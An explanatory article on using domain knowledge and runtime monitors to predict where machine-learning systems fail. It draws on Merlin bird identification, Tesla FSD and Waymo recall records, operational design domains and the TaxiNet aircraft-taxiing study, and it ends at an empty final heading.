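# Using domain knowledge to predict where a learned system will fail

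## How a failure can be predicted before it happens

Failure prediction in machine learning means estimating whether a system's output is likely to be wrong before anyone acts on it. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than written instructions, so reading its code reveals little about where it will fail. But its errors usually cluster in certain conditions, and people who know the field, such as pilots, radiologists or strong Go players, can often name some of those conditions without knowing how the software works.

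Birdwatchers routinely predict such failures. Merlin Bird ID, a phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, records birdsong and names the species in real time. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID*, a guide for people who send their sightings to the eBird database, lists the sounds that tend to produce wrong names. Mockingbirds, catbirds and starlings can mislead the app because they imitate other species. The trills of Chipping Sparrows, Pine Warblers and Dark-eyed Juncos sometimes cause errors, as do rare species and regions with few records, whereas a song that never varies, such as the Eastern Phoebe's, is easy to identify. The guide's compilers could write this list without examining the app's neural network because they know birds and have watched the app make mistakes.

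A *failure region* is the set of inputs or environments on which a given learned system performs unacceptably. Merlin's consists of all the recordings that lead it to a wrong name, and nobody has identified them all. A *correlated feature* is an observable property of the input or surroundings, such as a mockingbird within earshot, that is more common when the system fails, whether or not it causes the failure. A *hand-written rule* is a condition that a person bases on such a feature to mark an input as risky, such as "doubt any other species reported while a mockingbird is singing" or, for a car, "reject if visibility is below 100 m". A *learned detector* is a model that estimates whether another model will fail on an input, and it is fitted to data instead of relying on conditions a person has listed. A *slice* is a subset of the data that shares a recognisable property, such as all the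 recordings with a mockingbird in them, and can be scored separately.

A *monitor* is any component, hand-written or learned, that checks a system while it runs and can raise an alarm. The *fallback* is what happens after the alarm. A human decides, a simpler controller takes over, or the system stops. With Merlin, the fallback is the birdwatcher. eBird asks users to verify every suggestion independently before they report it, if possible by seeing the bird, but not everyone does. In Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*, Tim Carney, a volunteer who reviews eBird records for several Maryland counties, says his workload has grown dramatically as more birders attribute their identifications to the app.

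A fallback also needs enough time to work. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and has a monitor meant to warn the driver when poor visibility degrades the camera images. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed nine incidents in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes its investigators examined, the monitor either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Those conditions included glare, which any driver would have predicted as a problem. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for further data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

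### Operating conditions, training data and the model itself

A monitor can compare the situation with the conditions the designers had in mind, compare the input with the training data, or look for signs that this particular model is going wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing monitors into these three kinds and tests all three on images of runways.

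A system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as which roads, what weather and what time of day. The term comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator has since adopted it. Because the conditions are explicit, an ODD monitor is usually a set of hand-written rules that compare sensor readings with fixed limits. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. eBird's instruction never to report a bird from a recording marked "Location Unknown" is a simple example. However, engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify a task in full, so they seldom have a complete list of the safe conditions. A model can therefore fail even when every stated condition is met, for example at noon on a clear day.

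An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike those in the system's training data. It may differ in appearance, as with rain or a noisy sensor, or in content, as with a photograph of a frog given to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Researchers use monitors that flag OOD inputs to predict failures because they expect a neural network to do well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on others. The approach is attractive because they can build such a monitor from the training data alone, with no record of past failures.

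Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, dispute that reasoning. They write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and any input outside that set is *out of model scope* (OMS). An OMS input is therefore one that the model gets wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. A different model has a different scope, even if the training data are the same. Usage is not yet settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same phrase more narrowly, for an input whose internal representation in the model lacks the features on which the model's prediction depends.

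A model can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and succeed on inputs that don't. Guérin and colleagues ran ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, on the 50,000 small photographs on which it had trained, and it misclassified 127 of them. Even a perfect OOD monitor would accept all 127, because they come from the training data itself. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training sets often contain examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

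Brightened photographs from the test set show that a network can succeed on unfamiliar input. The network classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, and 80.4% when they were brightened by a factor of 2. A monitor that rejected every picture at that setting would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. At a factor of 4, accuracy fell to 37.9%, and rejection starts to look sensible. The training data alone do not determine where between those settings a picture becomes "out of distribution".

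Even a perfect OOD monitor would miss the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues could simulate such a monitor because they had assembled the test sets themselves and knew which images came from outside. They tested 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two network designs for each. Where the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the network could not be right about them, so every alarm was justified. Even there, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median run. The share was larger for distorted images and for images that an attacker had altered.

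Asking people which images look strange does not solve the problem either. Guérin and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which two human annotators made that judgement, and they object that images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the network. The same objection applies to hand-written rules, because an expert who lists the conditions that would trouble a human is guessing what will trouble the network. The birdwatchers avoided this by compiling their list from the app's actual mistakes.

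Model scope is therefore what a user cares about, but nobody has Ω(x) while the system is running. An OMS monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as a low confidence score, unusual activity in the network's inner layers, or outputs that contradict one another, like an object that disappears from one video frame and returns in the next. Dario and colleagues note that checking for contradictions requires domain expertise, so expert knowledge can contribute here as well as through the ODD.

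### Scoring a rule

Four numbers describe how well a rule or detector predicts failure. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs on which the system fails. *Recall* is the share of failures that are flagged. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correctly handled inputs that are flagged. *Lift* is precision divided by the failure rate among all inputs, so a rule that flags inputs at random has a lift of about 1.

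Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs and fails on 200 of them. A rule flags 500 of the inputs, and the system fails on 100 of those.

| | System fails | System succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 100/500, or 20%. Recall is 100/200, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is 400/9,800, about 4%. The system fails on 2% of all inputs and on 20% of flagged ones, which gives a lift of 10. Of the 9,500 inputs that the rule doesn't flag, 100 fail, or about 1.05%. So if the fallback handles every flagged input safely, the rule roughly halves the failure rate.

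Whether this rule is good depends on the fallback, meaning what happens after an alarm. Accuracy alone doesn't help decide, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 98%, while the rule scores 95% (100 real alarms and 9,400 justified silences out of 10,000 inputs). If a person can look over the 500 flagged inputs in an afternoon, finding one real failure in every five is a good result. If each alarm stops a car on a motorway, four needless stops for every useful one may be worse than having no monitor. Guérin and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms from dependability engineering. Missed errors reduce safety, and needless rejections reduce availability, which is the system's readiness to deliver a correct service.

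Precision also depends on how common failure is, so precision measured in one setting is a poor guide to precision in another. If the rule's recall stays at 50% and its false-alarm rate at 4%, but the system improves until it fails on only 20 inputs in 10,000, the rule catches 10 failures and raises about 400 false alarms. Its precision drops from 20% to roughly 2.4%. The rule still separates failures from successes as well as before, but only about 1 alarm in 40 is a real failure, and the person who answers the alarms may well stop looking.

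### Failures that raise no alarm

Checking the flagged inputs is enough to measure precision. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator includes failures that nobody noticed. In the example, a person who checked all 500 flagged inputs would find 100 failures but would not know whether the rule had missed 5 more or 5,000.

Merlin shows how many failures can go unseen. The study behind the American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* paired a human observer with the app for 144 counts in 2023. The humans made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. Finding this gap required an independent listener, because Merlin's own detections don't show what it missed. Similarly, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes, and NHTSA believes the count of relevant crashes may be too low as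 a result.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that developers can measure how often a monitor for unfamiliar situations raises false alarms on ordinary data, but cannot put an absolute figure on the share of out-of-scope cases it catches, because they have no representative collection of those cases. A narrow hand-written rule is easier to reason about. The paper gives the example of a component intended for use only in Germany. If vehicles outside Germany account for half of all out-of-scope use, and a location check catches 99% of them, it catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of the total. Both figures are assumed for the example; in practice, developers would estimate them from available data and expert opinion. The 50% share is the less certain of the two because it depends on every other kind of out-of-scope use,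 and an expert who overlooks one will set the share too high.

The direct remedy is a random audit: draw a sample from the inputs that raised no alarm, establish the right answer for each, and count the failures. If the audit turns up 3 failures in 300, the estimated failure rate is 1%. If it turns up none, the true rate need not be zero, but it is probably small. With a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that a clean audit does not rule out at the 95% level. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is

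p ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 300 unflagged inputs finds no failures, the statistical rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among such inputs. In the worked example, the true rate is 1.05%, slightly above that bound, so an audit of 300 would find no failures only about 4% of the time.

If an audit of 300 unflagged inputs finds no failures, the resulting 1% bound on the failure rate guarantees a recall of only about 51%. One per cent of the 9,500 unflagged inputs is 95 failures, almost as many as the 100 that the rule caught. To support a claim of 90% recall, the audit would have to limit the missed failures to 11, which takes more than 2,000 checks with no failures found. When failures are rare and unflagged inputs are many, a strong claim about recall requires a large audit.

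The bound also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The auditor draws the sample at random from all unflagged inputs. A sample of convenient or recent cases carries no such guarantee.
- The checks are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive are nearer to a single observation than to 300. eBird's guide makes the same point to users who argue that Merlin named a bird 20 times: a sound that misleads the app once can mislead it repeatedly.
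- The auditor recognises a failure on seeing one.
- The system, the rule and the mix of inputs stay as they were during the audit.

Even when all of this holds, the bound applies only to an average. The system could fail on every input in a slice that makes up 0.5% of unflagged inputs, and an audit of 300 would still include none of those inputs more than a fifth of the time. Anyone who suspects such a slice can sample it separately.

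### Features that cause failure and features that accompany it

A rule can use a feature to predict failure even if the feature doesn't cause it. Surgical ink, however, may well be a cause. Doctors mark skin with it, and the marks appear in close-up photographs of moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network for melanoma recognition on three image sets of 130 lesions each. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so it classed more harmless moles as melanoma. If the ink is responsible, a simple fix is to photograph the mole before anyone marks the skin.

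Now suppose that the mockingbirds in a town favour supermarket car parks. Merlin would be wrong more often in car parks than elsewhere, so the rule "doubt Merlin in car parks" would have lift. But the mockingbirds cause the errors, not the car parks. If the birds move to the cemetery, the rule will keep flagging car parks needlessly and miss the errors in the cemetery.

A feature that merely accompanies failure stops predicting it when something breaks the feature's link to the real cause, such as a new season, a different hospital or a change in who uses the system. The break can go unnoticed because the rule keeps raising alarms at the usual rate. Changing the feature while holding everything else fixed shows whether it is a cause. For a skin-cancer classifier, this could mean adding ink to the image of an unmarked mole and checking whether the score changes. For a birdsong app, it could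 mean playing the same recording in a car park and in a nearby field. If car parks only accompany the app's errors, it should name the same bird both times. Where such an experiment is impossible, an accompanying feature may still be the best warning available, but it needs to be checked again whenever the surroundings change. Removing the feature also wouldn't repair the system. The app would be no better at identifying birds if people stopped using it in car parks.

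Rules based on true causes of failure can expire as well, because those causes are always specific to one model. According to eBird, Merlin used to confuse the Philadelphia Vireo and the Red-eyed Vireo, whose calls sound alike, so often that the app no longer includes the Philadelphia Vireo among its possible answers. A rule to doubt every Philadelphia Vireo that Merlin lists is therefore no longer useful, because the app never lists one. But the two birds still sound alike, and Merlin now can't identify a real Philadelphia Vireo.

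## Automated driving: operating conditions written by engineers

Carmakers take the vocabulary for writing an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the standard's definition, which covers weather, location, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Each feature of a driving system can have its own ODD, so a car may keep steering itself in heavy traffic but switch off automatic lane changes.

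J3016 also grades driving systems by who must respond when the conditions no longer hold. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's FSD, a human driver must supervise at all times and notice the problem. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without help from anyone on board. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs Level 4 robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

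### How engineers set the limits

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the example of automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car finds its own space. They first list what the car must be able to do and what each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the light, the angle of the sun and the layout of the car park.

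Next they take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and trace its causes with a fault tree. This diagram links events with "and" and "or" down to measurable conditions. The car may fail to see the pedestrian because of fog, rain or low sun, or it may see the pedestrian but brake too late because of snow or gravel on the ground.

Each condition then gets a unit and a set of limits. The two engineers measure fog as visibility in metres and divide it into five bands, from 1,610 m or more down to less than 60 m. Rain counts as light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm. Each limit has a quantity, a comparison sign and a value, such as "visibility ≥ 244 m". While the car is moving, software fills in the current local value and checks whether the statement is true.

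Separate limits for each quantity are not enough, because the conditions interact. How far a car needs to see depends on how fast it is going. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a.

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², needs about 36 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 148 m from 130 km/h. If fog cuts visibility to 100 m, the car can stop within that distance from 60 km/h but not from 130 km/h. The speed limit therefore has to depend on visibility. At 100 m, the highest permitted speed would be about 105 km/h, and lower on a wet road, where the car cannot brake as hard.

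### One condition under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets limits on the use of automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives the car on a motorway while the driver does something else. Each manufacturer declares its own operating conditions within those limits. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment raised it to 130 km/h from January 2023.

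The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed up to the system's maximum, which implies a minimum distance that its sensors must cover. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for fog and other conditions that reduce the sensors' range. The strategy could be, for example, to prevent the system from being switched on, slow the car down or hand control back to the driver.

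The next step is a sensor check, but ordinary cars have no instrument that measures visibility directly. Software has to estimate it from indirect signs, such as how far ahead the camera can detect lane markings or how much laser light the droplets scatter back. It can also check whether the camera and laser results are consistent. If the estimate is 300 m when the true visibility is 80 m, the car is outside its ODD without triggering an alarm.

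If the check works, the car issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. Unless it has a severe fault, it must then keep driving for at least 10 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a halt with the hazard lights on. In the 10 seconds before the driver has to do anything, a car holding its speed covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. The second figure is more than three times the visible distance in thick fog, so a car travelling at that speed needs to slow down as soon as it detects the fog. Britain's Department for Transport has questioned whether 10 seconds is long enough for a distracted driver to take back control safely.

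### Known and unknown dangers

In the fog example, the car can crash even if nothing breaks, because fog may keep a working camera from detecting what is ahead. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind, in which a system does harm because its design or sensing is not good enough for the situation.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. An empty motorway at noon is known and safe, while low sun shining into a camera is known and unsafe until somebody deals with it. An expert's list leaves out the scenarios that nobody has considered, including those the system would handle unsafely.

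For a known unsafe scenario, developers can improve the system, restrict the ODD so that the car avoids the situation, or show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They cannot write a rule for a scenario they don't know about, so the standard calls for them to search for unknown ones by analysing hazards, combining conditions at random in simulation, driving long distances on varied roads, and monitoring the vehicles after release. They decide beforehand how much evidence is enough. Once they find a scenario, they can treat it like any other known one. The search can show that further unsafe scenarios are probably rare, but it can never show that none remain.

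Two sets of NHTSA records show how this works out in practice.

### Tesla: a known condition and a late warning

Glare, fog and dust were always known dangers for a car that relies on cameras. Tesla developed its visibility monitor, which NHTSA is now investigating, when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. In one of them, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. When NHTSA closed this first phase on 18 March 2026, it had nine crashes on file and the investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. That day NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, and widened the scope to about 3.2 million vehicles. It is also reviewing six more recent incidents.

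While reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes like those nine, in similar surroundings and with late or missing warnings. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that depends on the same cameras as the driving software is poorly suited to detecting these failures, because glare can blind both at once.

The remedy so far is a software update. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on the update the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. Tesla also claimed, on an earnings call in April 2025, that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA's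 concern nevertheless covers both the original monitor and the updated one.

Calculating a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how often drivers used FSD in glare or fog without crashing, and the investigation documents do not include that figure. The lift of a plausible rule such as "do not use FSD in low sun" is therefore unknown.

### Waymo: six recalls in nineteen months

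A Waymo recall is a formal report of a safety defect. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so nobody has to take a car to a garage, and the company often fixes the software before filing the report. The table covers six recalls from 2025 and 2026. Its figures come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, except those for November 2026, which come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

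| Report | Condition | Vehicles | Events | Did the car detect it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Not always | Software, complete by 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | School buses with red lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Yes, but it drove on | Software, complete by 17 November 2025 |
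| May 2026 | Flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Yes, but it only slowed down | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Not always | Freeway restrictions, then software |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11, no collisions | Not reported | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | Yes, until something hid the officer | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

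Any experienced driver could have listed these conditions in advance, and Waymo had anticipated at least some of them. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had identified collisions with chains and gates as an area for improvement in internal reviews before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. NHTSA knew of seven collisions then, and Waymo later told it of nine more. Some resulted from how the system detected the barrier and others from how it responded. Waymo claims only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

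Waymo's cars detected school buses and stopped for them, but a second rule sometimes overrode the rule to stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars are also meant to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts what other road users are about to do. After the change, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and pulled out to clear the road. The rule against blocking buses had existed for some time without causing this problem. In the incident that prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA, a car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off.

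The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026, after every car had received the new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times.

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it classed as potentially too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company narrowed the ODD the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The report calls these restrictions "additional", which suggests that Waymo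 already had flood limits and had set them too loosely.

Waymo's cars showed both kinds of failure in freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction work. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Some of them failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

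By the autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

### What written limits achieve, and where they stop

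People can read written limits and find mistakes in them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined some of their limits automatically from simulated drives, and two of the published rules contradict each other. Under one rule, the parking system is outside its ODD at any speed above 43.79 km/h in certain light, sun and visibility conditions. Under the other, in the same conditions, it is inside the ODD above 56.64 km/h as long as the rain is not too heavy. At 60 km/h on a dry day, both rules apply, so the system is classified as both inside and outside its ODD. A careful reader can spot this inconsistency in a few minutes, but it would be far harder to find inside a neural network.

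Written limits are also easy to test. If a system must hand over control below 244 m of visibility, a tester can try it at 240 m and 250 m. Such a sharp limit is somewhat artificial, because the danger barely changes between the two distances. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore replace the yes-or-no limit with a probabilistic model that uses the measured conditions to estimate how far to trust the object detector at that moment. This describes the risk more accurately, but somebody still has to choose the confidence level at which the car stops.

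The company or the state can also enforce limits. Waymo changed the flood restrictions for 3,791 vehicles within a day, long before it had a lasting repair. California could ban freeway driving because "freeway" is a category common to the regulator, the company and the car's map. It would have been much harder to order Waymo to avoid every scene where its software might misread a row of cones.

Both restrictions use features that correlate with a condition the cars could not be relied on to handle. One uses a weather warning and a low-lying road as a proxy for deep water, and the other uses a freeway as a proxy for a closed lane. These proxies produce many false alarms. Most freeway trips involve no closed lane, so a blanket ban cancels many safe journeys to prevent a few dangerous ones. The ban also does nothing about closed lanes on city streets, where Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis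 after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the cars still operate normally.

The more serious objection is that a limit doesn't protect against a condition that nobody has listed or that the car cannot sense. A day after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone, another met a rolling roadblock, in which police drive in front of freeway traffic to slow it all down. Rivers reports that the car tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder. A rule about cones and closure signs would not have covered this, because a rolling roadblock needs neither.

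Developers usually find the missing entries by driving, and rare ones take many miles to find. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet covered about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. It received 12 citations for passing school buses in about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If violations occurred independently at that rate, a million-mile trial before the software's release would have had about a 43% chance of containing none. The true rate was higher, since police do not see every violation. Waymo's own monitoring detected the earliest known case on 22 September 2025, and the last cars received the new software eight weeks later.

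## Aircraft taxiing: finding the conditions that mislead a camera

Waymo found many of the gaps in its limits by driving on public roads. In a simulator, engineers can look for such gaps before a vehicle moves, and they can rerun a failure with one thing changed. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did both with TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for a research project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not intend it for service. The researchers looked for the conditions under which TaxiNet fails, worked out the causes and retrained it.

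TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction (the heading error). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The network has only 24 layers, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), but researchers still use the task. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests a verification method on a variant called TinyTaxiNet.

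### The requirement and the score

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many test runs started outside that limit, up to 8 m from the line, so Fremont and colleagues loosened the requirement for those runs. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

A simple pass or fail hides how bad a failure was. The software therefore also computes a *robustness* score, ρ, which is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails. Let e(t) be the aircraft's distance from the centreline, in metres, at time t. For the strict requirement, the score is the smallest margin during the run:

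ρ = min over t of (1.5 − e(t)).

An aircraft that never strays more than 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 m scores −2.5. For the looser version, the software repeats this calculation from every possible starting moment s in the first 10 seconds and keeps the best result:

ρ = max over s ≤ 10 of [min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − e(t))].

Analysts can use the score to rank runs from safest to least safe. A search program can use it to move towards conditions that bring the aircraft closer to failure, even before any run has failed.

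### Choosing what to vary

An attacker who can alter individual pixels can make many networks fail, but such failures say little about ordinary runways. Fremont and colleagues instead varied six quantities that any pilot would recognise. They described them in Scenic, a programming language for stating what a scene may contain and how likely each possibility is. VerifAI, an open-source testing toolkit, then drew test cases from that description and ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane. The six quantities were:

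- the aircraft's position along the runway, from 0 to 2,000 m;
- its position across the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline;
- its heading, up to 30° off the runway's direction;
- the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.;
- the clouds, in six types from clear to stormy;
- the rain, which was absent in two thirds of runs.

Some later methods search for failures without expert-chosen features, but here people decided what to vary and by how much. They allowed rain only with clouds that can produce it. They also chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in 10 seconds, so that a failed run was caused by a fault in the system rather than an impossible task.

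In the first round of experiments, the Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used to train TaxiNet, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. Afterward, Boeing told them how it had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. The published numbers come from the second round.

In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the looser requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. These percentages depend on the test program as much as on the network. Half of the starting positions were more than 4 m from the centreline, which is not typical of taxiing, so the percentages don't predict how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport.

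### From failed runs to causes

VerifAI stored the conditions and score of every run in a table, and the analysts plotted the score against one condition at a time.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to track the line in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attributed to dim light. Consistent with this explanation, the aircraft did much worse at 8 a.m. under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky.

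Performance was similar along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the score fell to around −30, which corresponds to an aircraft more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and simulator images showed that the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings. Safety engineers can foresee this kind of problem without running a test. The hazard analysis in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which also deals with camera-guided taxiing, lists obscured centreline markings as a possible cause of leaving the runway.

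Between 2 and 3 p.m., TaxiNet did badly under a clear sky, although the pictures were bright and sharp, and it did better under stratus. Brightness could not explain the errors, because the network did very well at noon. When the analysts compared images from different times, they saw that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that the shadow is far less visible under cloud.

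Fremont and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the shadows. With the sky clear and the aircraft's starting position fixed, they ran TaxiNet at times spread evenly over the day, once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon in the ordinary runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows. Nobody could do this experiment on a real runway, and it gives much better evidence of a cause than the plots do. The explanations for the early morning and the intersection are plausible, but the researchers did not test them in an equivalent way.

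The analysts could find the shadow even though it was not one of the six quantities, because time of day and cloud, which were, together determine whether a shadow appears. An expert's list can therefore help analysts find a cause the expert never thought of, as long as something on the list affects whether that cause is present. The analysts could not have found the effects of snow or a different airport's paint this way, because none of the six quantities changes either.

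The analysts also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, to check which part of the system was at fault. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the controller was sound and every failure came from the network.

The search originally included the position and appearance of a tyre mark drawn on the runway, because tyre marks seemed a likely disturbance. The mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so the team removed it.

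### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues trained three new versions of the network, each on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original choice | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Sample spread evenly over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

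Most of the improvement came from training on varied conditions. Each percentage comes from about 4,000 runs, so chance alone could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the one between 3.9% and 0.6%. Performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. But the networks trained on general samples still could not handle the intersection, where the markings are missing from the picture in any light.

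For the last version, the team took half of the training images from between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres from the line. Elsewhere, this version did worse than the other retrained versions. Fremont and colleagues suggest a larger training set might help, and consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

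A search program can also find such weak spots. The team had VerifAI test the 82% network repeatedly, shifting the test conditions towards those that produced failures. After about 1,200 runs, it was placing 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 m and another 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, the same stretches that the analysts had picked out by eye.

Adding images of known failures was less useful. The team trained the network with the 82% success rate further on its old images plus 20% more. Success rose to 85% when the extra images came from the general test conditions, stayed at 82% when they came from the failures the search had found, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection.

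The number of intersection images does not explain that drop. The extra images raised the share taken between 1,350 and 1,550 m from about 10% to 25%, roughly the same share as in the 86% network's training set. But that network was trained from scratch and also had extra images from the beginning of the runway. Either difference could matter, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Knowing where a network fails was enough to choose the extra images but not to predict their effect, so the whole system needed testing again after each change.

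### Writing the findings down as rules

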